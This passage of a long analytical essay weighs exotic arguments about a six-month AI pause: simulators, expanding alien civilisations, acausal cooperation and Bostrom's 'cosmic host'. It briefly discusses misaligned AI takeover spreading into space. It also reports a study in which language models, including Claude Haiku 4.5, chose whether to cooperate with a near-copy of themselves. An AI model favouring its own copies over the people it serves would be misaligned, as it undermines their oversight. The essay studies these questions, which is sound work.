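With these figures, simulators who wanted only to save computing would favor the delay, unless a fixed end date were about a thousand times less likely than an end at superintelligence. That doesn't yet give the members a reason to vote for the pause. The simulators would also have to act on how much computing a run uses, for instance by ending a demanding run early, and whoever chose the stopping rule presumably had some idea of how much it would need. Their interests can also conflict with ours. Under a fixed end date, the delay that saves them 499.5 units deprives the people in the simulation of six months of better medicine.

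Bostrom tentatively puts these cost effects among the less important considerations. He gives more weight to the possibility that simulators, as part of a wider "cosmic host" of powerful beings, want us to build superintelligence eventually and so dislike delays that could become permanent.

### Why a short simulation makes the far future count for less

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that the possibility that we live in a simulation strengthens the case for helping people now relative to protecting the far future. If most copies of us live in short-lived simulations, most of them have no far future to protect. But when we help people now, our copies do the same, so the help is repeated many times. This argument doesn't require the simulators to react to anything.

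Let V be the good that an action would do in the far future of a real world, v the good it would do soon, and N the number of short-lived simulated copies of that world. If the copies all act as we do, the total long-run good is V, because only the real world has a long run, while the total short-run good is (N + 1) × v. The copies therefore shrink the advantage of the far future by a factor of N + 1. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a million copies and an 80% chance of none should expect about 200,000 times as much short-run good as a single world would give.

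Most of that dampening comes from treating the copies' actions as results of one's own choice. A member who counts only her own world, and thinks it has a 20% chance of being a short simulation, multiplies the weight she gives the far future by 0.8 and leaves the weight of the present unchanged. If she previously thought the far future mattered a billion times more than the present, she will now think it matters 800 million times more. So the dampening is dramatic only for people who accept some form of acausal influence, the supposed relevance of one's choice to agents one cannot affect.

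The possibility that we live in a simulation also doesn't clearly favour either speed or delay. At an initial risk of 20%, members who counted future generations had reason to wait about 29 years, and members who counted only the living had reason to wait about eight months. Giving the far future less weight moves the first group towards the shorter wait. But the second group's short wait depended on the 1,400 years of life that follow a successful launch, and a short simulation doesn't contain those either. If the simulation ends on a fixed date in the near future, an early launch would bring a few years of better medicine, which might be worth having if the launch were safe enough. If it ends when we build superintelligence, nobody lives past the launch, so delay is better.

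### Living close to the event

People who work on AI sometimes have an extra reason to suspect that they are in a simulation. Bostrom asks what someone like Elon Musk should think, given that the odds against being in his position seem to be a billion to one. Simulators may be more interested in famous people, and they might run partial simulations in which only important people are conscious. Important people would then have a disproportionate share of all human experience. Bostrom calls the theory behind this kind of reasoning "murky".

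*Our Reality* proposes that our world is a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal. Such an AI would want to know what rival superintelligences it might meet in space and what they value. It could find out by simulating evolved species like ours that go on to build them. The post argues that this explains why we find ourselves living just before superintelligence arrives.

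By 2026 Scott Alexander also gave the simulation hypothesis a high probability, partly because he was so close to the development of AI. One objection was that the same curiosity leads people both to arguments like this and to work on AI. That explains why people who think about the argument tend to be close to the technology, but it doesn't explain why so few people in history have been in that position, which is what the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

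Musk's version works only if most people in the simulations are not conscious. If everybody in them were conscious, famous people would be as rare inside the simulations as outside, and fame would be no evidence of being simulated. Suppose there are 1,000 partial simulations, each with 1,000 conscious insiders, and one real world that also has 1,000 insiders. An insider should then be 99.9% confident of being simulated. But in those simulations, nearly everyone the pause would affect has no experiences, so neither late medicines nor extinction would harm them. This is awkward for a legislator, who would need far better grounds than her own prominence before voting as if her constituents felt nothing. The paperclip version avoids this problem because a simulation could include everyone but cover only these few years.

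Even so, evidence that we live in a simulation would not help the adviser much. A paperclip maximizer that wants to learn what kind of AI we build has good reason not to interfere, since rewarding or punishing a pause would spoil its data. It would presumably end the simulation once it had the answer, so a pause would give everyone a little more time. Working close to AI is no evidence that the simulators are watching the vote or would respond to it.

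### The simulators' motives

The adviser's argument can now be put as a product. The extra chance of termination that the pause brings is

P(simulation) × P(they would act on the pace of AI) × (P(they punish delay) − P(they punish haste)),

where the last two probabilities assume that they would act. The example in the opening section used 20% and one in ten for the first two factors, which makes 2%. If the simulators are as likely to punish haste as delay, the last factor is zero and so is the result. If they are certain to punish delay, the result is the full 2%. That is still below the 3.8% that would cancel the benefit of the pause at an initial risk of 50%.

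At an initial risk of 20%, where 0.07% is enough to cancel the benefit of the pause, the adviser needs only a 51.75% chance that the simulators punish delay, against 48.25% that they punish haste. So a very slight leaning about what the simulators want can decide a close vote. Doubling the probability that we live in a simulation would double the effect, but a different view of the simulators' motives can reverse it.

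That makes the simulators' motive the weakest step for anyone who does not share Schwarz's doubts about the premise. People have proposed that simulators might be studying history, entertaining themselves or predicting their rivals, and none of these purposes gives them an obvious reason to punish a six-month pause. An adviser who wants to defend the argument should first explain when the simulation is supposed to end and how anyone could know.

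## Work out what other civilisations would imply

Suppose the adviser drops the argument about simulators and argues instead that other civilisations may be spreading through the universe, and that a pause would let them take galaxies our descendants could have had. To judge this, the members first need to know how much we would lose by delaying if there were no other civilisations.

### The cost of delay in an empty universe

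*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives we forgo by delaying space settlement. It takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours, to hold about 10¹³ stars and assumes that each could support 10 billion people. If a life lasts a century, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers can run minds. Even on the lower estimate, a six-month pause forgoes about 5 × 10²⁰ lives, some sixty billion times the number of people alive today.

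Bostrom himself concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would lose only a tiny share of the possible value. He estimated that cutting the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His conclusion holds for anyone who adds up the value of lives and doesn't discount later ones much.

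EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* puts the share of the universe's usable resources lost each year at about one part in ten billion, an estimate it credits to Paul Christiano. The universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect its resources to decay much faster than that, and the evidence seems to support this. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates the loss directly in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, the region we could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or three galaxies out of about 20 billion. At that rate, it would take 50 million years to lose 1%.

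Let L be the share lost per year, t the length of the delay in years, and p the chance that we survive to use the resources. A delay that raises this chance by d is worthwhile if (p + d)(1 − Lt) > p, which for small losses means roughly

d > p × L × t.

If the survival chance is 80%, the loss is one part in ten billion a year and the delay is six months, d has to be at least 4 in 100 billion. In the baseline model, where safety improves by 10% a year, the same delay lowers a 20% risk by about one percentage point, which is about 250 million times that minimum.

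A fixed yearly loss also works exactly like a discount rate, so it fits into the earlier formula for the best launch date with an infinite prize. Members who counted future generations wanted to wait about 29 years at an initial risk of 20%, because they assumed a 0.1% yearly danger to civilisation from other causes. If receding galaxies were the only loss from waiting, they would wait about 180 years, until the risk had fallen to one in a billion. We can't count on safety research improving at 10% a year for that long. Still, *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) has good reason to reject a "grand strategy of haste".

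### Why the universe may be filling up

The best-known case for expecting rivals comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. The paper starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early.

Evolution probably had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n such steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce something like us. Cancer follows the same pattern, since it typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell.

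The number of hard steps is difficult to estimate precisely. If e hard steps happened on Earth within a window of about 5.4 billion years, each step and the time left over at the end should average about 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5 steps. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which implies 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use a power of six in their model and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

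About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today, once those planets have had trillions of years to complete the steps.

The proposed explanation for why we arose so early is that "grabby" civilisations will soon fill the universe. These civilisations expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others like us from arising there, so any civilisation that arises in empty space would have to do so early.

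The model has only three parameters. The number of hard steps gives one, and our own date gives another, assuming it is a typical date for such a civilisation to begin. The third is the speed of expansion, which must be high because we see no sign of other civilisations. From these, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

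The weakest point is probably the assumption that planets around long-lived stars can produce advanced life. These planets may keep one face permanently towards the star, or lose their atmospheres to flares. If none of them can produce advanced life, we may not be surprisingly early, and there is much less need for aliens as an explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life must follow a path close to Earth's, and that ocean-covered worlds would avoid most of the problems. They also call their model plausibly over-simplified. It relies heavily on a single data point, the date at which we appeared, so a member could reasonably treat it as a serious possibility and still think it much less likely than not.

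### What an empty sky can exclude

This premise is easier to test than the simulation hypothesis. A civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as waste heat, so its galaxy should look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared. Ord suggests searching galaxy surveys for egg-shaped regions with missing galaxies or odd spectra. They would look egg-shaped rather than spherical because light from the far side takes longer to reach us.

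According to Hanson and colleagues, regions like this would typically look much larger than the full moon. We see none. If the changes are obvious, this counts strongly against expansion at less than about a third of the speed of light, and also counts against somewhat faster expansion. In their scenario with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, fewer than a quarter of new civilisations see no such regions. By Bayes' rule, seeing none therefore reduces the odds of that scenario, relative to there being no expanding civilisations, by a factor of more than four.

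If alien civilisations expand at almost the speed of light, we would get hardly any warning before they arrived. The sky would look empty whether or not they existed, so its emptiness isn't evidence either way, just as no observation could reveal a perfectly hidden simulation. This makes the premise nearly untestable for fast aliens, although we could test it for slow ones. Fast expansion is also more likely under a model that uses the empty sky to estimate their speed.

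Searches for signals exclude much less, because it is hard to detect signs of technology around even a tiny fraction of the stars in our own galaxy. The physicist Adrian Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that we may also hear nothing because species that advertise themselves get wiped out, or because intelligent species worry about this and keep quiet. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could postpone visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone outside its territory. Our observations therefore rule out only neighbours that are conspicuous and expand slowly.

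Olson (2016) found in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that an expanding civilisation, if astronomers discovered one, would almost certainly limit how far our descendants could spread. But the two civilisations might not interact for millions or billions of years, so the members would learn little about the next six months even if they waited for better searches and one succeeded.

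We might learn more from a signal from inside our own galaxy. Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate implies that we should expect to find one quiet civilisation active there now only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than ten million to one. Hearing from one would therefore suggest that very few civilisations at our stage ever reach other stars, perhaps partly because of disasters that still lie ahead of us. AI takeover would be a poor explanation, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would itself count as grabby.

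### A race for galaxies

Rivals do increase the losses from delay. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody will have settled it before we arrive. These losses may also be permanent. In June 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours drew on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to argue that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. An attacker has to aim using information millions of years old, while the defender can deflect an incoming missile with very little effort.

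Suppose two civilisations spread at the same speed and stop where they meet, T years after we set out. If we set out a year later, the border moves towards us by half the distance we would have covered in that year. The radius of our territory shrinks by a fraction of 1/(2T), and its volume by about 3/(2T). This rough estimate ignores the expansion of space, and it overstates the loss by assuming rivals at the same distance on every side.

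The table compares this loss with the cut in risk needed to offset a six-month delay, assuming an 80% chance of survival. Both columns are in parts per billion.

| Assumption | Share lost per year of delay | Cut in risk that pays for six months |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals, one part in ten billion a year | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| No rivals, Ord's figure | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Rivals meet us in 2 billion years | 0.75 | 0.3 |
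| Rivals meet us in 200 million years | 7.5 | 3 |
| Rivals meet us in 6 million years | 250 | 100 |

The last row is an extreme case, because even in the faster of two scenarios for which Hanson and colleagues give detailed figures, only 1% of civilisations meet a rival that soon. Even then, cutting the risk by one in ten million (0.00001 percentage points) is enough. The baseline pause cuts a 20% risk by about one percentage point and a 1% risk by about 0.05 percentage points.

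The adviser is right that a race for space is a reason to go faster. Such a race can make a year's delay thousands of times more harmful than it would be in an empty universe. But it would decide the vote only if the pause did essentially nothing for safety and the other considerations were almost perfectly balanced. This conclusion doesn't yet account for how little anyone can predict over such periods, which is the main objection in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*.

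### Hurrying for fear of attack

The economist Wim Naudé recommends accelerating AI as a precaution against aliens. One of his two arguments draws on the dark forest hypothesis, in which civilisations hide from one another and strike first because none can trust the rest. On this view, we need advanced AI before another civilisation finds us.

Earth is an easy target. Wiblin points out that its orbit is predictable billions of years ahead, and that a civilisation with the energy of a whole galaxy could destroy it with a laser in microseconds. He takes our survival as good evidence that no such hostile civilisation is nearby. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because we wouldn't exist to consider the question if one had destroyed Earth long ago.

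Distance is a better reason to be calm about the vote. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a distance of about 6 million light years to the nearest large galaxy outside the small group that includes Andromeda and the Milky Way. Any attack from Andromeda that reaches us this century left millions of years ago, and nobody there could learn of the legislature's decision for another 2.5 million years.

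The pause would therefore matter only if an attack arrived during the six months in which a faster programme had its defences ready and a slower one did not. If an attack is certain to come in the next million years and is equally likely at any time, the chance that the pause matters is one in two million, assuming the defences would work.

The argument can also plausibly be reversed to favour delay. If conspicuous species get wiped out, as Kent suggests, a superintelligence that starts dismantling planets or building around the Sun might draw the attack. Delay would then keep us hidden for longer.

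Aliens much closer to Earth could react in time. A probe might already be watching from within the solar system. But if it would act no matter when a superintelligence appeared, the probe resembles the simulators who end the simulation at launch. A 20% chance of such a shutdown lengthened the best wait by less than a month.

### Who would use the space instead

So far, we have counted every galaxy that goes to another civilisation as a loss, but whether it is one depends on what that civilisation would do with it.

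Maxime Riché explores this question in a series of posts that begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. According to the title of one post, other civilisations would recover 84% or more of our cosmic resources. If they would also use those resources as well as we would, the far future would lose at most 16% as much value from human extinction as it would in an empty universe. It would lose no value if we reached galaxies after other civilisations had claimed them, because those civilisations would use them equally well.

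This reduces the weight of the far future, as a short simulation would. But someone who thought the far future mattered a billion times more than the present would have little more reason to favour speed after a cut to 16%.

An AI catastrophe may also differ from other kinds of extinction. If an asteroid kills us, the galaxies stay free for other civilisations. A misaligned AI might spread through them itself, and if first settlers keep what they take, it would shut those civilisations out. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* argues on similar grounds that if aliens would settle space in our place, nuclear and biological risks matter less to the long-term future and keeping misaligned AI out of space matters more.

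The launch model can show what this does to timing. Take the infinite prize again, with m₀ as the yearly danger to civilisation from causes other than AI and r as the rate of safety progress. Let c be the share of the future's value that others would recover if one of those other causes destroyed us, and suppose they would recover nothing after an AI takeover. The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to

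m₀ × (1 − c)/(m₀ + r).

With no aliens, c is zero and, as before, the members should launch when the risk falls to 0.9%, which takes about 29 years if it starts at 20%. If c is 84%, they should wait until the risk falls to 0.15%, which takes about 46 years. The longer wait is better because the other disasters that might strike in the meantime would now do the universe little harm. If a failed AI would stay on Earth, c applies to both kinds of disaster and the best wait is again about 29 years.

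So one alien scenario makes the best launch date years later, but it would change few votes on a six-month pause. Members who count future generations already wanted to wait at any AI risk above 0.9%, so only those who put the risk between 0.15% and 0.9% would switch to supporting the pause.

They would also need a view about what aliens value, which astronomers could not learn just by discovering other civilisations. For Wiblin, whether humans should settle the galaxy depends on whether we are better than the average civilisation that would replace us. Someone who expects nothing good from unknown aliens should set c to zero, which removes the extra 17 years. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI would use the galaxies just as well as aliens would has no reason to add those years either.

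## Work out what acausal influence would imply

Distance was a good reason not to fear an alien attack during the pause, but the adviser's next argument applies at any distance. It extends the earlier example of a faraway legislature whose vote runs in parallel with this one. A large enough universe probably contains many such legislatures, and the adviser thinks the members should consider what happens in all of those places. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) develops the idea at length, but it is easier to see in a two-player game.

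### Playing against a near-copy

Two players sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 units, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual advice is to defect, because that earns one unit more whatever the other player does.

Now suppose the other player is a near-copy of you, who thinks as you do but has forgotten some childhood memory and is better at basketball, and there is an 80% chance that your choices match. If you cooperate, you should expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units. If you defect, you should expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Your choice is evidence about what the copy does, even though it doesn't affect the copy's choice.

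Causal and evidential decision theory both rank acts by expected value. They differ over which probabilities go into the sum. For an act A and its possible outcomes O,

causal expected value = the sum of P(if I did A, O would happen) × value of O,

evidential expected value = the sum of P(O, given that I do A) × value of O.

A causal decision theorist treats the copy's choice as fixed, though unknown, and defects, while an evidential decision theorist cooperates. Under some newer theories, such as functional decision theory, a player should also cooperate with a copy, because both run the same decision procedure.

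The figures of 1.6 and 1.4 appear in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where language models played this game after learning how similar the other player was. At 80% similarity, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 defected in one response for the causal reason and cooperated in another for the evidential one. "Similar" is also ambiguous. If 60% similarity means a 60% chance that the choices match, defecting is better, by 1.8 to 1.2. Another response used a different reading, in which the other player's choice follows one's own 60% of the time and is otherwise independent. Cooperating is then better by 0.2. So anyone who quotes a degree of correlation should say how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if you do than if you don't. In this game, the evidential argument favors cooperating only if that difference exceeds 50 percentage points.

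Some correlations are also the wrong kind to support acausal influence. Oesterheld discusses an imaginary study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, against 10% of people who don't. One gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Among people with the gene, chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89%, and among people without it, from 11% to 8%. Chewing therefore protects people, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so a naive evidential reasoner would give it up. Oesterheld replies that the gene presumably works through an instinctive liking for gum, so someone who abstains because of the study learns little about her genes. Near-copies, by contrast, make matching choices because they follow the same reasoning.

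The correlation can stop mattering once you have better information about what the others will do. If you are about to post your answer in a game like this with 19 other people, and a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells you that 18 of them will defect, your own cooperation gives you almost no further evidence about them. For this reason Oesterheld expects the argument to matter little on Earth. A member might hope that her vote for a pause is evidence that Beijing will pause too, but diplomats can give her much better evidence about Beijing, whereas nobody can give her any about a legislature outside the observable universe.

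### Cooperation in a large universe

Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with such distant agents has five steps:

1. The universe, or a multiverse that contains it, is probably large enough to hold a great many agents, some of whom think about these questions as we do.
2. Our decision whether to cooperate with them is therefore correlated with theirs.
3. They don't all share our values, but some of them care about what happens in places they can never reach, including here.
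4. We can sometimes do a great deal for their values at little cost to our own, and they have similar opportunities.
5. If we take those opportunities, that is evidence that they do the same, and we can expect to gain more than we gave up.

Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or support art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value those things. Elsewhere, an art lover lives among plenty of art and plenty of misery, and could easily relieve the misery. Both do better by their own standards if each helps the other's cause.

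In the simplest version, all the agents choose alike. Each can produce an amount b for her own values, or an amount B for each of k others picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect help from k others, so helping is better when k × B is greater than b. The number of agents cancels out, and so does any extra weight an agent gives her own values. No one needs to repay the agent who helped her, so we could have reason to help those who can never do anything for us. Oesterheld called this *multiverse-wide superrationality*, but most people now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* introduces the subject and presents it as a crucial consideration for anyone trying to do the most good.

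Acausal influence gives a legislature little help in choosing a pace. Oesterheld's practical recommendations are to promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason well about decision theory. The last of these could support a six-month pause if researchers used the time to work on it, or count against one if the pause gave the lead to a developer with no interest in the subject. Distant agents would matter to the choice only if they cared when we build superintelligence, and they would have little reason to, since a six-month delay wastes almost none of the universe's resources.

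The adviser's version, in which distant legislatures vote as this one does, gives even less guidance. Suppose the pause is worth v here, and that voting for it makes each of N other legislatures more likely to pause by an amount d. If a pause is worth the same there as here, the total is v × (1 + N × d). That total may be enormous, but it has the same sign as v, so the correlation makes the vote matter more without changing which vote is better.

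A legislator's correlation with legislatures in more dangerous worlds gives her no reason to break a rule they share for deciding when to pause. In the baseline model, the pause shortens each person's expected life by about 16 years at an initial risk of 1%, and lengthens it by about 27 years at a risk of 50%. Suppose her world is at 1%, and her vote to pause makes each of ten equally populous worlds at 50% ten percentage points likelier to pause. Counting those worlds seems to turn her 16-year loss into a net gain, since it adds 10 × 0.1 × 27 = 27 years. But legislatures that reason as hers does will look at their own risk before voting. If they all follow the same rule, such as pausing when the risk is above 19%, the ten worlds pause and hers doesn't.

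### Weak correlations and unknown ones

Few distant agents can be near-copies of us, so their correlations with us are presumably weak. Oesterheld answers that there are enough agents to make up for this. Suppose 99.99% of them ignore the idea, but the rest include a billion whose chance of cooperating rises by one percentage point if we cooperate. We should then expect 10 million more to cooperate if we do.

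He denies that this is a Pascal's mugging. If a box holds a million balls and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue balls. Likewise, if the billion agents' responses are independent, the number of extra cooperators will almost certainly be within 10,000 of 10 million. This reply works only if the responses are independent. If the 1% is instead our confidence that acausal influence exists at all, there is a 1% chance of a billion extra cooperators and a 99% chance of none. The expected number is still 10 million, but it now depends entirely on that 1% chance. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, in which defenders of the idea answer common objections, accepts that the all-or-nothing case would be a Pascal's mugging but argues that this case is unlikely.

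Some agents may tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks they are rare, since evolution is unlikely to favour a mind that works out the sensible choice and then inverts it. It is also mathematically impossible for three people to all be opposites of one another. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Ann and Carol always match. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. For a million agents, Oesterheld's bound implies that the covariances between a typical agent's choice and everyone else's cannot add up to less than −0.25, but can add up to about 250,000. So unless we are unusual, our total can be large only if it is positive. Oesterheld is unsure whether this gives us a reason to assume that positive covariances dominate.

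A more damaging possibility is that we are correlated mainly with agents who share our values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which this is plausible. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes an earlier case for the same conclusion. If so, those agents already do what we would like, so there would be nothing to trade, and the argument would give us no reason to serve anyone else's values. Oesterheld is right that a method of deciding can go with almost any set of goals, but people don't choose by method alone, and a person's goals may well affect whether she finds this argument persuasive.

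Nobody has measured any of these correlations, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that did some of this work, doesn't currently treat it as a priority, according to its *Overview* of the field.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

A member who finds all this unconvincing might still give evidential decision theory a probability of 1%. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein, 2021) argues that this can be enough reason to act as the theory recommends.

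The main example has two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains either ten doses or none. You may take B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in B if she expected you to take only B, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Causal reasoning favors taking both, because the contents are already fixed and A holds an extra dose. Evidential reasoning favors taking only B, because people who do so nearly always save ten lives.

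Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only B. Under evidential decision theory, taking only B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. With 99% confidence in causal theory and 1% in evidential theory, the weighted stakes are 0.99 lives for taking both boxes and 0.088 for taking only B, so taking both is better. Taking only B would be better if the evidential stakes were more than 11.25 times as large.

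Correlated agents can supply that factor. If your taking only B raises the probability that each of 1,025 other people in the same position will do so by one percentage point, the evidential stakes rise by 1,025 × 0.01, or 10.25 times the original amount, to 11.25 times. The causal stakes stay at one life, because you don't cause anyone else's choice. MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 a modest requirement, given estimates that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. The evidential stakes rise only for people who care about the strangers whom the others would cure, not for someone who wants only her own cure.

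This calculation assumes that we should hedge by weighting each theory according to our confidence in it and what it puts at stake. Suppose box B may hold a million doses and box A holds a stick of gum. Even a fairly convinced causal theorist may feel it would be foolish to risk the million doses for the gum. Or suppose you could pay five dollars to read a book from the future that settles the dispute. Someone certain of either theory would consider the money wasted, but with lives at stake most of us would buy the book. This suggests that our uncertainty about the theories should affect what we do.

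It also assumes that a life saved counts equally in both theories. Such comparisons are very hard to make between moral theories, since there is no obvious exchange rate between, say, breaking a promise and losing some happiness. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare because they concern how to pursue what we value, not what to value. Both can use the same values for outcomes and differ only in the probabilities. In response to critics who suspect that this biases the result, they describe a case in which it lowers the evidential stakes. You are choosing boxes of money for charity, and an evil twin, whose choices always match yours, is choosing boxes half as full for a cause that undoes the charity's work. Adding the twin leaves the causal stakes at $10,000 but reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800.

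Evil twins are also the basis of a good reply. A universe with many agents who share our reasoning and values may contain just as many who share our reasoning but want the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that any imbalance makes the evidential stakes large in one direction or the other. But knowing that an imbalance exists doesn't help a member who has no idea which way it goes. If she thinks the two directions are equally likely, the expected effect is zero. She would need some reason to expect more good twins than evil ones. Her own existence may be such a reason, since it shows her that at least one agent has both her values and her way of reasoning.

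Someone unsure about decision theories should also be unsure about how to handle that uncertainty. One alternative to hedging is to follow the theory you find most probable, but choosing between these two rules seems to need a further rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that it has a solution. They also show that the wager survives in an infinite universe if we compare totals within larger and larger regions around us. Awkwardly, this method can change the ranking of two worlds when the same people, with the same lives, are in different places.

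*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* defends such cooperation but concedes that it is uncomfortable to act on a worldview one finds absurd just because more would be at stake if it were true. It argues that nobody should be confident enough in causal decision theory to find the alternative absurd. Expert opinion offers some support for this. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 20% would take only one.

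For Friday's vote, the wager matters only if the two theories disagree about the pause. Suppose the pause is worth 1 unit here, and distant agents would mildly prefer that we didn't have it. If a member votes against it, her vote is evidence that those agents do similar favours for her values. Suppose each favour is worth a thousandth of a unit, and her vote raises her estimate of its probability by one percentage point. If she gives evidential theory a probability of 1%, there must be more than 10 million such agents before she should vote against the pause. A large universe could easily contain that many. But if distant agents would mildly prefer the pause, the same numbers give her more reason to vote for it, so the adviser has to say which outcome those agents prefer.

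### What the cosmic host might want

Bostrom has tried to work out what acausal influence would imply. His cosmic host is whatever entity or set of entities has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because it could come about in several independent ways. Even where it has no direct control, the host might have influence by predicting how we behave and adjusting what it does elsewhere in response. If we care about those places, we have a reason to take its wishes into account. We might also come within its reach later.

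Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, as clubs and countries do, and that we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The moral reasons are like the one you have to leave the window open in a shared sleeping compartment when everyone else wants it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it. Humans are not much use to the host at present because we don't know its norms, often wouldn't want to follow them, and can do little beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could do better in all three respects, so the host may want us to build one. The host would risk little if the superintelligence were aligned with it, because the superintelligence would shut itself down if it discovered that the host would rather it didn't exist.

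Bostrom considers three ways in which the timing of superintelligence could matter to the host. The first is the mere passage of time, but a century either way is negligible on an astronomical scale. Timing may matter more if the host cares about the creatures living here now. People alive today make up roughly 5% of everyone who has ever lived, so the 30 million or so who would die during a six-month delay are about one in five thousand of that total. Digital minds complicate this, since their numbers may be doubling every year. A one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double the total time they have lived by the time it arrives. The computing power the simulators need could be a reason for either speed or delay. Bostrom tentatively considers all of this fairly unimportant to the host.

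He gives much more weight to the chance that we never build superintelligence. Racing could lower that chance, or raise it by starting a war that ends civilization, but he thinks most delays raise it. The yearly risk of extinction is low now, but the risk of permanent stagnation may not be, because the event that causes it could happen long before anyone notices. He compares this to a supertanker that is still moving after its engine has been wrecked. Both risks seem likely to grow as weapons improve and AI makes it easier to censor dissent and detect lies.

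How much a delay adds to this risk depends on the kind of delay. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor works out how to build superintelligence and voluntarily waits to check its safety mechanisms. In the second, campaigners persuade world leaders, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, to ban running any advanced AI model anywhere. The developer's pause tends to limit itself, because competitors catch up. During the global moratorium, opinion may harden, and the agencies that enforce the ban gain staff, skill and influence, along with an interest in continuing it. Bostrom therefore thinks the moratorium is more likely to become permanent.

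The legislature's bill falls between them. Like the moratorium, it creates a law and someone to enforce it, but it binds only one country, so foreign competitors would keep catching up and the pressure to lift it would grow. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the developer's check, but it would be compulsory and would be repeated for each much stronger model.

Timing could also affect what sort of superintelligence we build, but Bostrom finds the direction very unclear. A later start gives researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match the intended ones. An earlier start might mean less spare computing power and a less explosive takeoff, which could also help. It also isn't obvious that the host would prefer an AI aligned with us. Human wishes seem fairly easy to satisfy, since most of us would choose one galaxy for certain over a 1% chance of a hundred,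 and an AI with such modest wants would be easy for the host to accommodate. Misaligned AIs may want everything. But if alignment failures all lead to the same goal, and the host consists mostly of AIs that came about that way, it might welcome another.

Bostrom therefore concludes only that, other things being equal, the host appears to disfavour delays that significantly raise the chance that we never build superintelligence. He is less concerned about short, self-limiting pauses, and he thinks the host may well prefer that we solve alignment first, provided the resulting superintelligence is friendly to the host.

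We can use the baseline model to quantify "significantly". At an initial risk of 20%, a six-month pause raises the chance of a good launch from 80% to about 81%. A host that wanted only a well-aligned superintelligence would object to the pause if it added more than about 1.3 percentage points to the chance that we never launch. A host that would be just as happy with a misaligned one would object to any increase in that chance. So how much weight to give the risk of never launching depends on what kind of AI the host wants, which is less clear. Even without a host, the members would have worried about a permanent ban because their descendants would lose the benefits, so they should be careful not to count that loss twice.

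### Climbing the ladder

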